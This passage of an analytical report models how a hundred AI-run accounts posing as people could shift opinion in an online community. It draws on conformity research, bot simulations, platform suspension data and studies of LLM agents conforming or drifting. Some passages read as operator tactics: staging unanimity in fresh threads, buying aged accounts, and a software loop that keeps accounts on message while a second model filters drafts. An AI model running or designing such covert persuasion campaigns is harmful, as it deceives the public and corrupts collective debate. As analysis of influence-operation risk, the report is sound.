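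The study also shows that it is hard to keep people talking, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions. Talking with each of the 9,900 people for 14 minutes a week would take 2,310 hours a week, or about 23 hours for each of 100 human persuaders. A well-funded campaign could already pay for that. AI can do the persuaders' work cheaply, but people still have to choose to take part.

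### When the other side has the better arguments

So far, this report has assumed that A and B are equally easy to argue for. Mobilia's 2012 model predicts which side wins when one is more persuasive and the other is more committed.

The model has two radical parties that never interact and a group of centrists between them. When a radical and a persuadable centrist meet, the radical is more likely to make the convert, by a margin δ (delta). Some of the centrists are stubborn. If their share of the population is at least

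δ / (1 + δ)

everyone else ends up in the centre. Below that share, the more persuasive radicals survive alongside the centrists.

The running example fits if we drop one of the radical parties, treat the other as the people who hold A, and treat the centrists as supporters of B. With a for the share of the population that holds A, b for the share of persuadable people who hold B, measured against the whole population, and z for the accounts' share,

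rate of change of a = a(δb − z)

Under plain copying, conversions between ordinary people cancel out. Here they favour A in proportion to its supporters' persuasive advantage, δ, which counteracts the accounts' steady conversion of people to B. If A's supporters are 10% more persuasive, B stops gaining support from the 100 accounts' efforts once 1,000 people hold it, because A's supporters then win people back as fast as the accounts convert them. Converting everyone would take 910 accounts, or 3,334 if the advantage were 50%.

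Mobilia shows that, as in the naming game, chance eventually produces complete agreement on B even below the threshold, but the wait grows exponentially with population size. For 100 accounts facing a 10% disadvantage in this community, the number of rounds has hundreds of digits.

The advantage δ applies to everyone who holds a position, whereas the AI experiments measured the skill of individual persuaders. That skill increases an account's effective weight. If each account argues twice as well as an ordinary member, the 100 accounts count as 200, and they stall at 2,000 converts instead of 1,000. Their converts argue no better than anyone else, so the majority's advantage still limits how far their position spreads. The 100 accounts could win everyone over only if A's advantage were about 2% or less.

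The accounts' success therefore depends partly on which position they promote. If B is easier to argue for than A, each convert helps to make more converts, and the accounts' commitment to B matters much less. If the community holds A for good reasons that its members can explain, even excellent writing may not make up for B's weaker case.

### Eighty AI agents among 200 simulated people

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine LLM persuasion with group dynamics. It simulated discussions among 200 people, each played by an LLM with a profile based on a real Reddit user's history. The researchers then added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority and ran the discussion for 50 rounds. The table shows the share of simulated people who held the agents' position at the end.

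| Topic | Agents' position | Without agents | With 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | in favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues conclude that coordinated agents can steer a population's beliefs, but their 80 agents made up 29% of the 280 participants, equivalent to about 2,900 accounts in the community of 10,000. The agents did not win a majority on any topic. When the researchers varied the number of agents in the abortion discussion, 5 or 20 had no detectable effect, and a difference first appeared at 40, or 17% of participants. On that evidence, 100 accounts in 10,000 would have no detectable effect.

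In another test by He and colleagues, however, a single agent among 50 simulated people raised the share against abortion from 10.4% when nobody saw its posts to 42.9% when everybody did. That agent made up 2% of the group but had a larger effect than the 80 agents in the main abortion run. They take this as evidence that a platform can make up for a small number of agents by amplifying their posts. The result also suggests that the findings depend heavily on how the simulation distributes attention.

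Their explanation for the differences between topics fits poorly with their own figures. They attribute the large shift on capitalism to weak consensus and the tiny one on feminism to strong consensus. Yet without the agents, 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and about 80% in favour of feminism. The LLMs that played the people may instead have adopted some positions more readily than others, much as LLM populations in the naming game were biased towards certain letters and words.

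The simulated people are the main reason for caution. Profiles raised their accuracy score for reproducing users' initial stances from 0.39 to 0.68 out of 1, which is still far from exact. The researchers also measured stance from what the simulated people posted, so the results concern expressed opinion. And an LLM processes any post included in its input, whereas nearly all of the Facebook users scrolled on without opening the comments.

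He and colleagues also removed the 80 agents partway through. When they did so at round 10, opposition to abortion ended only one percentage point higher than it did without agents, but when they waited until round 30, it ended 5.5 points higher. The agents had influenced the whole group at once, so simulated people who had changed their stance could keep reinforcing one another. Participants in the persuasion experiments returned to friends who had not encountered the AI, and most of the effect on them wore off.

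## How a false appearance of agreement affects what people say and adopt

A reader can adopt a position because most people around her seem to hold it, even if she has seen no good argument for it. She can't see their opinions directly, so she infers them from posts, replies and likes, all of which an operator with 100 accounts can fake.

Psychologists distinguish between informational and normative influence. In informational influence, people treat the majority view as evidence. If ten hikers each say that a path is flooded, it probably is. In normative influence, people go along with the group to avoid disapproval, and may repeat its view or keep quiet while privately believing something else. A false majority can change what readers believe if they take it as evidence, but may change only what they post if they just fear disapproval.

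### What people say aloud and what they write down

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch had volunteers judge the lengths of lines aloud after planted participants had all given the same wrong answer. Volunteers erred 2.8% of the time with one planted participant, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three, after which the effect levelled off, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). An operator of AI accounts might therefore need only three in a conversation, provided nobody else disagreed with them.

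*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Asch's design to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Its 165 participants were split into four groups. A control group answered alone. A second group joined a video call with six confederates, who on 12 of the 18 dilemmas all gave an answer that most people would reject. The other two groups heard the same kind of answers from what they took to be an AI system, which gave one group no explanation and the other a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The supposed AI was a confederate playing recorded messages in a synthetic voice. Everyone outside the control group answered aloud and then in writing on a private form.

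| Source of influence | Conformity score (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| One AI voice, with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| One AI voice, no reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

By this score, the AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the six people, although with roughly 40 participants in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The score is hard to interpret because it measures the distance from answers that the researchers derived from the control group, who had heard nobody else, yet the paper treats a shorter distance as a sign of more conformity.

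Most of what people said in front of the human group differed from what they then wrote, which suggests that they were avoiding disapproval. With the AI, people almost always wrote what they had said. One participant told the interviewer, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

AI-run accounts pose as people, so they might produce the same pressure as the human group did. But the experiment compared six people with one AI voice, so it can't show how people respond to a majority of AI systems. A forum member can also stay silent, unlike the participants, who had to answer in front of six people.

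### Several AI voices in one conversation

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Groups of agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, but five had no more effect than three, much as Asch had found with people.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) varied how many agents disagreed with the participant. Each of the 127 participants chatted as a group with three GPT-4o agents and re-rated their opinion after each of four exchanges. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later.

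On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest, and a lone opponent changed them least. On value questions, such as policy preferences, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. One would expect this if people treated agreement as evidence, since a majority is a better guide to facts than to one's own values. When the opposition grew gradually, participants' confidence rose later but stayed high, perhaps because each convert looked like new evidence.

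Lee and Lee attribute these effects to the pattern of agreement, regardless of what the messages say. Their design doesn't fully separate the pattern from the content, because three opponents also write about three times as many opposing messages as one. They also found that when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held to their original view more firmly.

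Other findings conflict. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a study suggesting that people treat AI as a search tool and don't see agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews studies with robots, including one version of Asch's experiment that found no significant conformity and another that found some. It also cites an experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. An operator could imitate this by having one account appear to persuade another.

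Simple signs of approval seem to have little effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from either an apparently human account or an openly labelled bot, and compared them with users who got nothing. Across 2,442 observations, the awards did not make people post more, and bot awards described as the result of a lottery were followed by fewer contributions. Recipients were more likely to reply to the apparently human account than to the bot. One award from a stranger is a much weaker signal than a thread full of people who agree, and the researchers avoided political forums, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a staged majority.

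### How silence spreads

According to the spiral of silence, a theory from the 1970s, people who disagree with an apparent majority stop speaking because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so more of them stop. A vocal minority can come to look like the majority without changing anyone's mind.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process and added bots. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up as little as 2% to 4% of the network could tip the visible climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and how densely connected the network was. In the community of 10,000, that would be 200 to 400 accounts.

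Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the same rules of behaviour and set them out in detail. Each agent has a fixed opinion, a fixed willingness to censor itself and a level of confidence that changes. At each step it looks at those of its contacts who are speaking and calculates

climate = (number who agree − number who disagree) / (number who agree + number who disagree)

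Contacts who have gone silent don't count toward this figure. The agent adds the figure to a running total, which can't fall below zero, and the model converts the total into a confidence level between 0 and 1. The agent speaks if its confidence exceeds its willingness to self-censor.

Suppose Maya holds A, and ten of her contacts are speaking, six for A and four for B. The climate is 0.2, so her confidence grows. If three AI-run accounts start speaking for B, the climate becomes −1/13, about −0.08. Her confidence then falls a little at each step, and unless the balance changes, she eventually stops speaking. Her friends then hear one fewer voice for A, which may be enough to turn the climate against one of them.

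People in this model never change their minds. Cabrera and colleagues state that the theory predicts changes in what people express, not in what they privately believe. The 2% to 4% in the simulation by Ross and colleagues is therefore not comparable with the critical mass in the naming game, where people drop the old name.

The effect also depends on the population being divided at the start. Cabrera and colleagues gave each opinion to about half of their 1,000 agents. If Ross and colleagues started from a similar split, each side would have dominated about half the time without any bots, and the bots would have raised their side's chances from one in two to two in three. When Cabrera and colleagues made the split more uneven than 70 to 30, the smaller side fell almost completely silent. In a community where all 9,900 people hold A, B has no silent supporters who might speak up, and an A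 supporter with 99 friendly contacts would hardly notice one account backing B.

#### Whether people behave this way

A false majority can silence people only if it changes their estimate of what others think and that estimate affects whether they speak. The evidence for the second step is stronger. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) cites meta-analyses that found a strong link between perceived support and willingness to speak, including online. For the first step, Cabrera and colleagues cite research finding that what people saw on social media only slightly affected their estimate of overall opinion.

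Because posts can't show how many people are keeping quiet, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (*Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, 2025) privately surveyed active members of political Reddit communities and compared their views with what people posted there. In an earlier experiment on vaccines, Sharevski, Jachim and Florek (*To Tweet or Not to Tweet*, 2020) found that misrepresenting majority opinion made pro-vaccine users less willing to speak.

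#### From silence back to belief

Silence can affect belief indirectly, because people can't learn from views they never hear. Aranda and colleagues added silence to the DeGroot averaging model. An agent speaks only if a large enough share of its contacts have opinions close to its own, but every agent keeps averaging what it hears. In one version, silent agents drop out of the average, while in the other, their last public statements still count.

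If silent agents have no influence on others, the population still reaches consensus when everyone can hear everyone else, but it may not on other networks. If their earlier statements still influence others, consensus can fail even when everyone can hear everyone else. Aranda and colleagues also simulated networks of more than two million agents, in which silence tended to reinforce the dominant view.

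They didn't include stubborn agents, but the earlier averaging formula shows how silence could help the 100 accounts. Against 200 stubborn defenders of A, the accounts moved everyone else a third of the way to B. If half the defenders went quiet and dropped out of the average, everyone else would end up halfway to B. If their old posts still counted, the result would stay at a third. X's main feed excludes posts more than 48 hours old, so a defender who goes quiet there would soon stop counting. But people who defend a position whatever they hear are probably among the last to go quiet.

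### A voting game with bots

In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (*Nature*, 2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues tested how people respond to a distorted picture of how others intend to vote. They recruited 2,520 people for 120 games. Each four-minute game had 24 players, including any bots, in two parties of 12. Players watched a live poll of a few others, three from each party in the basic version, and could switch their intended vote at any time.

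If more than 60% of the final votes went to a player's own party, the player earned 2 units. If more than 60% went to the other party, the player earned 0.5. If neither party got more than 60%, nobody earned anything. Players had a reason to stick with their party, but also a reason to abandon it if it seemed certain to lose. They exchanged no arguments, so the polls were the only way to influence them during the game.

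Stewart and colleagues varied which players appeared in each player's poll. Every player appeared in the same number of polls, but a party could still gain an advantage if its members' appearances were distributed efficiently. Four supporters in a poll of six are enough to make a party look like the winner, so a party that fills all six places wastes two. The researchers call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts so that one side wastes its votes.

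They also ran games with six bots that always voted for their party and were placed where their votes would most influence the polls.

| Arrangement | Average vote share | Games in which a party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls, no bots | 48% (neither party favoured) | 55% |
| Polls that favour one party, no bots | 57% for the favoured party | 45% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side, no bots | 51% (neither party favoured) | 15% |
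| Bots in one party | 53% for the favoured party | 18% |
| Bots in both parties | 50% (neither party favoured) | 0% |

The arrangement of the polls moved votes more than the bots did. When only one party had bots, that party gained a small but statistically significant lead in votes but did not win significantly more games than its opponents. The bots had a larger effect on agreement, which became about a third as common. When both parties had bots, every game ended in deadlock. This resembles the copying model, in which a few stubborn agents on each side prevent consensus.

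Even this six-point lead, 53% to 47%, may overstate how many people the bots won over. If the total includes the bots' own votes, the favoured party received about 12.7 of 24 votes on average, and the bots cast six of those. The 18 human players would then have given it fewer than seven votes on average, and six of those players belonged to that party anyway.

The bots made up a quarter of all players, the same proportion that overturned a name the group had agreed on in the experiment by Centola and colleagues. Participants in that experiment had no reason to prefer either name, but half the players here earned four times as much if the other side won.

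Stewart and colleagues then simulated their players' behaviour on larger networks where some people had far more influence than others. Gerrymandered networks could shift the vote by up to 40% between parties of equal size, and could give a majority to a party half as large as its rival. An operator with few accounts would want to control who sees them, but a platform's ranking system determines much of that.

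### Groups that mix people and AI agents

The naming experiments by Centola and colleagues used only people, and the LLM populations consisted only of models. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in the same groups. Each group of 24 described the same abstract shape, made from geometric tiles, over 40 rounds. In each round, software paired the members at random, and each wrote one English sentence about the shape. Both partners then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. Human participants earned more for higher scores and knew that any partner might be an AI.

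The agents all ran on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and their only instruction was to earn as many points as possible. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between members' descriptions in the final round.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8% |
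| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | −23% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −15% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

With three agents, the agents seemed to move towards the humans' way of describing the shape more than the reverse, though three agents are too few to be sure. With eight or more, the humans clearly moved more. In the middle of the range, neither side adapted fully to the other, and agreement fell. When agents made up 75% of the group, it agreed well again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape.

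What the groups agreed on also differed with the number of AI agents. The group with three agents settled on descriptions of a recognisable scene, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the mostly AI group, with 18 agents, listed geometric parts, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the descriptions drew comparisons with real things, the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. People in the group with 18 agents were also less likely to say they agreed with the description their group had reached.

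#### Why the agents pulled people towards them

Copies of one model tend to describe a picture in similar ways, so the agents' descriptions were alike from the start. They also changed less than people's did. A person who met several agents therefore heard much the same description each time, while the other humans were still trying different ones.

Chen and colleagues checked this with three more groups, each with eight agents. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners, told those in another to keep their own wording as stable as possible, and used a smaller model for the agents in the third. To measure influence on content, they divided the agents' contribution to the group's ideas by their contribution to its vocabulary. A ratio above 1 means the agents contributed more to the group's ideas than to its vocabulary.

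| Eight agents among 24 members | Final agreement | Ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate | no significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to persist | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The agents told to persist are this experiment's closest match to stubborn agents. They weakened agreement by almost 10% compared with ordinary agents, but had more influence over its content. In the basic naming game, a committed group this large would bring everyone to its own name. People in this experiment apparently found it harder to match partners who wouldn't compromise, and 40 rounds may have been too few for the persistent agents to win everyone over. An operator who wants a new consensus might do better with accounts that start flexible and become firm later, since Chen and colleagues describe roughly this pattern as the most influential.

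#### Resistance to partners who seemed to be AI

After the game, each person reviewed nine exchanges, guessed whether the partner had been human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. People were less willing when they thought the partner was AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale after allowing for other factors. They were more willing when the description was close to what the whole group was saying.

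In the group with 18 agents, this resistance reversed, and people were about 0.9 points more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that pressure to conform had overcome people's reluctance. A simpler explanation is that people wanted to earn more money, and matching the agents was by then the best way to score. People's guesses about which descriptions came from AI may also have depended on their ratings, since someone who disliked a description could have been quicker to attribute it to an AI.

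#### One group for each condition

Each condition has exactly enough people for one group of 24, so the table compares five groups. Each variation with eight agents adds one more. Members of a group influence one another, and a group that happens to find a good description early will agree more, whatever its share of agents. The statistical tests can't separate this luck from the effect of the agents. The dip in the middle might disappear with ten groups at each level.

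The result at 75% depends on six people, and all the agents came from one model family. Every group described the same neutral shape, which nobody had a prior commitment about. The groups also started with no convention, so the agents were helping to form one rather than trying to overturn an existing one. Chen and colleagues write that their findings quantify when the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues warned about becomes possible. The findings would need to be replicated before anyone relied on the particular percentages.

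### How much agreement 100 accounts could fake

The smallest share of agents that Chen and colleagues tested was 12.5%, or 1,250 accounts in the community of 10,000, and even then the people seemed to lead. The bots in the voting game would be 2,500 accounts in the same community. Neither experiment is evidence that 1% of accounts could determine what a whole community agrees on.

A small group has a better chance of dominating a single conversation. If the 100 accounts posted at random, a reader who saw comments from 20 members would find three or more of the accounts among them only about one time in a thousand. But an operator can send three accounts to each of 33 new threads at once, and anyone who arrived early would see unanimous support for B.

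One person disagreeing would end that unanimity, and Lee and Lee mention the idea that a single dissenter can reduce the pressure to conform. In a community that agrees on A, nearly every reader could be that dissenter, but most readers never reply. If one reader in a hundred does, there is an even chance that the first 69 readers will see no dissent. If one in a thousand does, that number rises to about 690. The tactic should therefore work best on factual questions that few members feel able to answer, because people then have the most reason to treat agreement as evidence.

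Silencing people takes more accounts. Under Cabrera and colleagues' rules, the accounts must outnumber the people among someone's contacts who speak for A. In a subgroup where 30 people regularly speak for A and everyone can see everyone else, that would take 31 accounts, so the operator could do this in three such subgroups. Cabrera and colleagues found that silence was less likely to spread across a whole network when its communities had few links between them. Silence is therefore least likely to spread from isolated subgroups, which are the easiest to take over.

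If members in those three subgroups stopped defending A, visitors would see a forum that appeared to support B. All 9,900 people could still vote for A in a secret ballot held the same day.

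## What happens when accounts are removed or do not hold their position

A stubborn agent in a model takes part from the first round to the last, but an AI-run account may last only a few days. The language model behind the account may also start to agree with the people it is meant to persuade.

A "fixed identity" can mean a fixed account, persona or position. The account is a registration on a platform, with an age, a posting history and followers. The persona is the name, photo and life story the account presents. The position is what it argues for. The models need only a constant position and continued contact with people who can change theirs. Under the copying rule, the equations are the same whether Maya picks up B from one account on Monday or from its replacement on Tuesday.

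Operators already treat accounts, personas and positions as separate things. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), firms that sell bot services reuse a pool of accounts and change the personas for each campaign, because new accounts are costly to create. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) tracked YouTube channels that new owners had put to a different use. Most of them escaped suspension and kept gaining subscribers after the change. Operators can also keep promoting a position after they lose the accounts they used to promote it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the actors behind Doppelganger, a persistent Russian influence campaign, moved from one large operation to several smaller ones after years of pressure from defenders.

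A replacement account can take over the old position at once, but it has to gain followers from scratch. When Meta removed an Iran-linked network in 2026, about 79,400 accounts were following at least one of its 31 Instagram accounts, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US Political Debate* (2026).

But established accounts also lose people's attention. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) found that 78% of the accounts a participant reposted in one month were not among those they reposted the next month. If people change which accounts they read as quickly as which accounts they repost, new accounts are at less of a disadvantage than follower counts suggest.

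### What remains after a removal

Suppose the 100 accounts face no stubborn opponents and the platform removes them all after 20 rounds. By then they have converted 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, of the 9,900 people. Under pure copying, nothing then pushes support for B up or down, so it stays at 18% on average.

Support in any single community then drifts until everyone agrees, which would take about 4,700 rounds on average, or 13 years at one round a day. The accounts have raised B's chance of eventually winning from zero to 18%, according to the rule that Mobilia and colleagues give for a population with no stubborn agents.

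With 200 stubborn human defenders of A, the accounts convert only about 15% of the persuadable people to B in 20 rounds. After the accounts are removed, the defenders keep winning people back, and support for B halves about every 35 rounds.

An anchor removes the effect faster. For each case, the table shows support for B (or, under averaging, the distance moved towards B) when the accounts are removed and 50 rounds later.

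| How people respond | At removal | 50 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, no stubborn opponents | 18% | 18% on average |
| Copying, 200 stubborn opponents | 15% | 5.5% |
| Averaging, no anchor | 18% | 18% |
| Averaging, 10% of weight on an original view of A | 7% | less than 0.1% |

For a convention, the outcome depends mostly on when the accounts are removed. In the naming game, A recovers if the platform removes them while A still leads among ordinary people. If B has already taken the lead, it goes on to win without them. The experiment by Centola and colleagues didn't test this, because the confederates kept using the new name until the end.

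### Keeping up the numbers

An operator can replace accounts as the platform removes them. Over time, the number active at any moment settles at

standing number = accounts created per day × average lifetime in days

To keep 100 accounts active, an operator must replace five a day if accounts last 20 days on average, and 50 a day if they last two.

The same formula applies to platforms' own figures. X told British lawmakers that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 12 months, or about 2.2 million a day, according to TechNave's *X suspended 800 million accounts in a year to combat spam* (2026). If those accounts had lasted two days on average, about 4.4 million would have been active at any moment. If they had lasted 20 days, the number would have been about 44 million. A large number of suspensions can mean that the platform catches accounts quickly or that operators create a great many.

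### How long accounts last on large platforms

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent dataset. The researchers identified 734,173 coordinated accounts that posted mainly in Chinese but appeared among the posts X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. The median time between an account's first and last post was about 1.8 days, compared with about 10 months for other Chinese-language accounts. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 97% of the coordinated accounts and 22% of a sample of the others.

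These accounts were easy to detect. Ichikawa and colleagues counted an account as coordinated if at least half its posts used wording that several accounts had repeated, and they note that this method misses AI-written text that varies its phrasing. Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims. An account may also have stopped posting because its owner had finished with it. The 1.8-day figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a carefully run AI account would last.

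The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence compared platforms by buying fake likes, comments, views and followers between September and November 2025 and checking four weeks later which of the accounts supplying them had survived. The table uses the removal rates in PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. The other columns assume that each platform removes accounts at a constant rate. They also assume, as a guess, that a new account takes 90 days to build up the audience of an ordinary member.

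| Platform | Removed after four weeks | Implied average lifetime | New accounts a week to keep 100 active | Ordinary members the 100 count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 9 days | 80 | 10 |
| X | 82% | 16 days | 43 | 18 |
| YouTube, Bluesky | 55% | 35 days | 20 | 36 |
| Facebook | 39% | 57 days | 12 | 50 |
| Instagram | 22% | 113 days | 6 | 69 |
| TikTok | 4% | nearly 2 years | 1 | 94 |

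Replacing removed accounts costs very little. PPC Land gives a price of 8.6 cents for a standard Facebook account, so the 12 needed each week would cost about one euro. Removals hurt the operator more by reducing the accounts' audience. Against 200 defenders with ordinary audiences, 100 accounts at full strength would hold a third of the persuadable people. With X's removal rate, they would hold about 8%, even with 100 accounts always running.

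When accounts last longer, an operator has more of them active at once, and each has a larger audience. If accounts last much less than 90 days, doubling their lifetime roughly doubles both, so the same supply of new accounts has about four times the influence.

The assumption of a constant removal rate may be wrong, since platforms sometimes remove accounts in bursts. Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices* (2024) describes a network that had lost about half its accounts by the time a report on it appeared. Three weeks later, 656 of its 663 remaining posts were still online. An account that survives the first round of suspensions may last much longer than average.

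Deleting a fake account doesn't always remove its activity. In the NATO test, VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts but only 30% of their activity, and Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts but none of the activity.

#### Accounts with a past

Operators can shorten the 90 days by buying or storing older accounts. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes their owners were probably storing them for later use. Meta discusses them under fraud, but a political operator could use such accounts too. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found that about 20% of 11,457 accounts offered for sale were no longer active, though their owners may have taken some of them down.

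A dormant account is old but has few readers. A bought channel may have many subscribers, but those who came for football clips may ignore its posts about taxes. Removing an account early prevents it from gaining either age or readers. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes one operation that the company removed before it could build an audience among real users.

### When commitment wanes

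An account can also survive and stop arguing for B. Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, studied committed agents who give up after hearing the opposing name w times in a row and then behave like everyone else. Their calculations fit the formula

critical mass ≈ 0.098 + 0.3 × 0.815^w

If the accounts never give up, the last term is zero and the critical mass is 9.8%. If they give up after ten opposing names in a row, it rises to about 13.7%, or 1,367 accounts in the community of 10,000. If they give up after five, it is 20.6%, or 2,058 accounts.

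Accounts in a small group are especially likely to give up their position because they hear almost nothing but the majority's name. If the 100 accounts gave up after hearing ten opposing names in a row, they would last about 11 rounds on average. They would then become ordinary members, leaving the community with no stubborn agents.

A minority needs to be larger when its members are unevenly committed. If every account gives up after ten opposing names, the critical mass is 13.7%. If half give up after five and half after 15, the average is still ten, but the critical mass rises to about 15.9%. Niu and colleagues explain that the weaker members soon drop out, leaving only the strongly committed ones to win others over. The minority does better if its most committed members are also its best connected.

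### Whether language models keep an assigned position

Language models that have not been told what to argue often move towards the user's position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) sampled 300 conversations with ten such models, and the model gave the same verdict in its first and fifth replies in only 31.5% of them.

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) put ten agents running on the same model in each group and had them discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. They gave five agents personas strongly in favour, such as a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity, and five agents personas strongly against. After every round, each agent answered six survey questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. They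 also ran the agents without any discussion.

| Model | Average change in score, no discussion | Average change in score, with discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

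Every agent stayed on its assigned side when alone. In discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended up off their assigned side, while all the GPT-4.1 agents, which ran on the oldest of the five models, stayed on theirs. The GPT-4.1 agents' positions still shifted, and some of that shift was away from the other side because the agents that supported subsidies became more extreme.

These agents had an easier task than the 100 accounts would, because each had four allies among its nine partners. In a community that agrees on A, nearly every reply would oppose the account. However, the agents had a one-sentence persona, which is a weaker constraint than an order to argue for B in every post. The survey also measured the view an agent reported, and an account could report doubts while continuing to post for B. Each result comes from only three to five runs.

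Models also respond to social pressure on matters of taste. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told each of six models that it privately preferred one fruit as a room decoration and that other members of its group preferred another. Four were more likely to vote with the others on a named ballot than on a secret one. Five were more likely to do so if the vote would count in their performance review.

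#### What a more capable model changes

More capable models do not seem to be consistently better at holding a position. In the tests by Bito and colleagues, the small Llama-3.1-8B never conformed, while the 70-billion-parameter version conformed every time on a named ballot. A small model may be less sensitive to the social situation. But conformity doesn't rise steadily with capability, since the named ballot hardly affected GPT-5.1, although it did affect the older GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also found that a smaller model changed how their mixed groups behaved. An operator would have to test each model and retest after every upgrade.

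A model that gives in to a majority may not have lost its earlier answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal states of four open-weight models that had yielded to a unanimous majority on factual questions. The models still represented the premise behind their original answer, and in two of them, artificially strengthening that representation brought the answer back. But readers see only what an account posts, so an account that gives in has the same effect on them whether or not its model retains the earlier answer internally.

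### Restating the position at every post

An operator can keep an account from drifting toward A over 20 rounds of discussion by changing the software, without waiting for a better model. The software can repeat the instruction to argue for B before every post, leave out of the prompt any earlier exchanges in which the account made concessions, and have a second model reject any draft that supports A.

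Accounts that sometimes change position can still shift the population if the operator keeps correcting them. Suppose each account copies other members as often as an ordinary person does, but the operator resets it to B once a round on average. With no opponents, the 100 accounts would still convert everyone, with a time constant of about 200 rounds instead of 100. Against 200 defenders, they would hold about 20% of the persuadable people instead of 33%. The zealot in Mobilia's 2003 model worked this way, returning to its favoured opinion at a fixed rate. On a line or a flat grid, that rate made little difference to the long-run result.

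If a random 5% of the accounts' posts argued for A by mistake, the 100 accounts would act like 95 stubborn supporters of B and five of A. Support for B would then level off at 95%, even without human opponents.

Leaving out earlier exchanges makes an account less convincing as a person, because it forgets conversations from the day before. But the operator could have the software store the persona's job, home town and past small talk, and discard every argument for A that the account has heard.

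## What happens when people or platforms can tell who is behind an account

In the models so far, people listen to an AI-run account as readily as to a person. On a real platform, readers who suspect an account may give its opinions less weight, and the platform may detect and remove some of the accounts. The platform could also require proof of personhood, where every account holder must show that they are a person with no other account there. This would limit how many accounts one operator can open.

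### What readers gain by discounting the accounts

If people give AI-run accounts a quarter of the usual weight, the 100 accounts count as 25. Against 200 stubborn human defenders of A, the AI-run accounts end up with 25/225, or 11%, of the persuadable people instead of 33%. Without opponents, the AI-run accounts still convert everyone, but it takes four times as long.

The table compares this with other ways readers might respond, all under the copying rule.

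| How readers treat the 100 accounts | Long-run share at B, with 200 defenders | Time constant, with no defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Like anyone else | 33% | 100 rounds |
| Everyone gives them a quarter of the usual weight | 11% | 400 rounds |
| Half the readers ignore them and half notice nothing | 20% | 200 rounds |
| Everyone counts them as a single voice | 0.5% | about 10,000 rounds |

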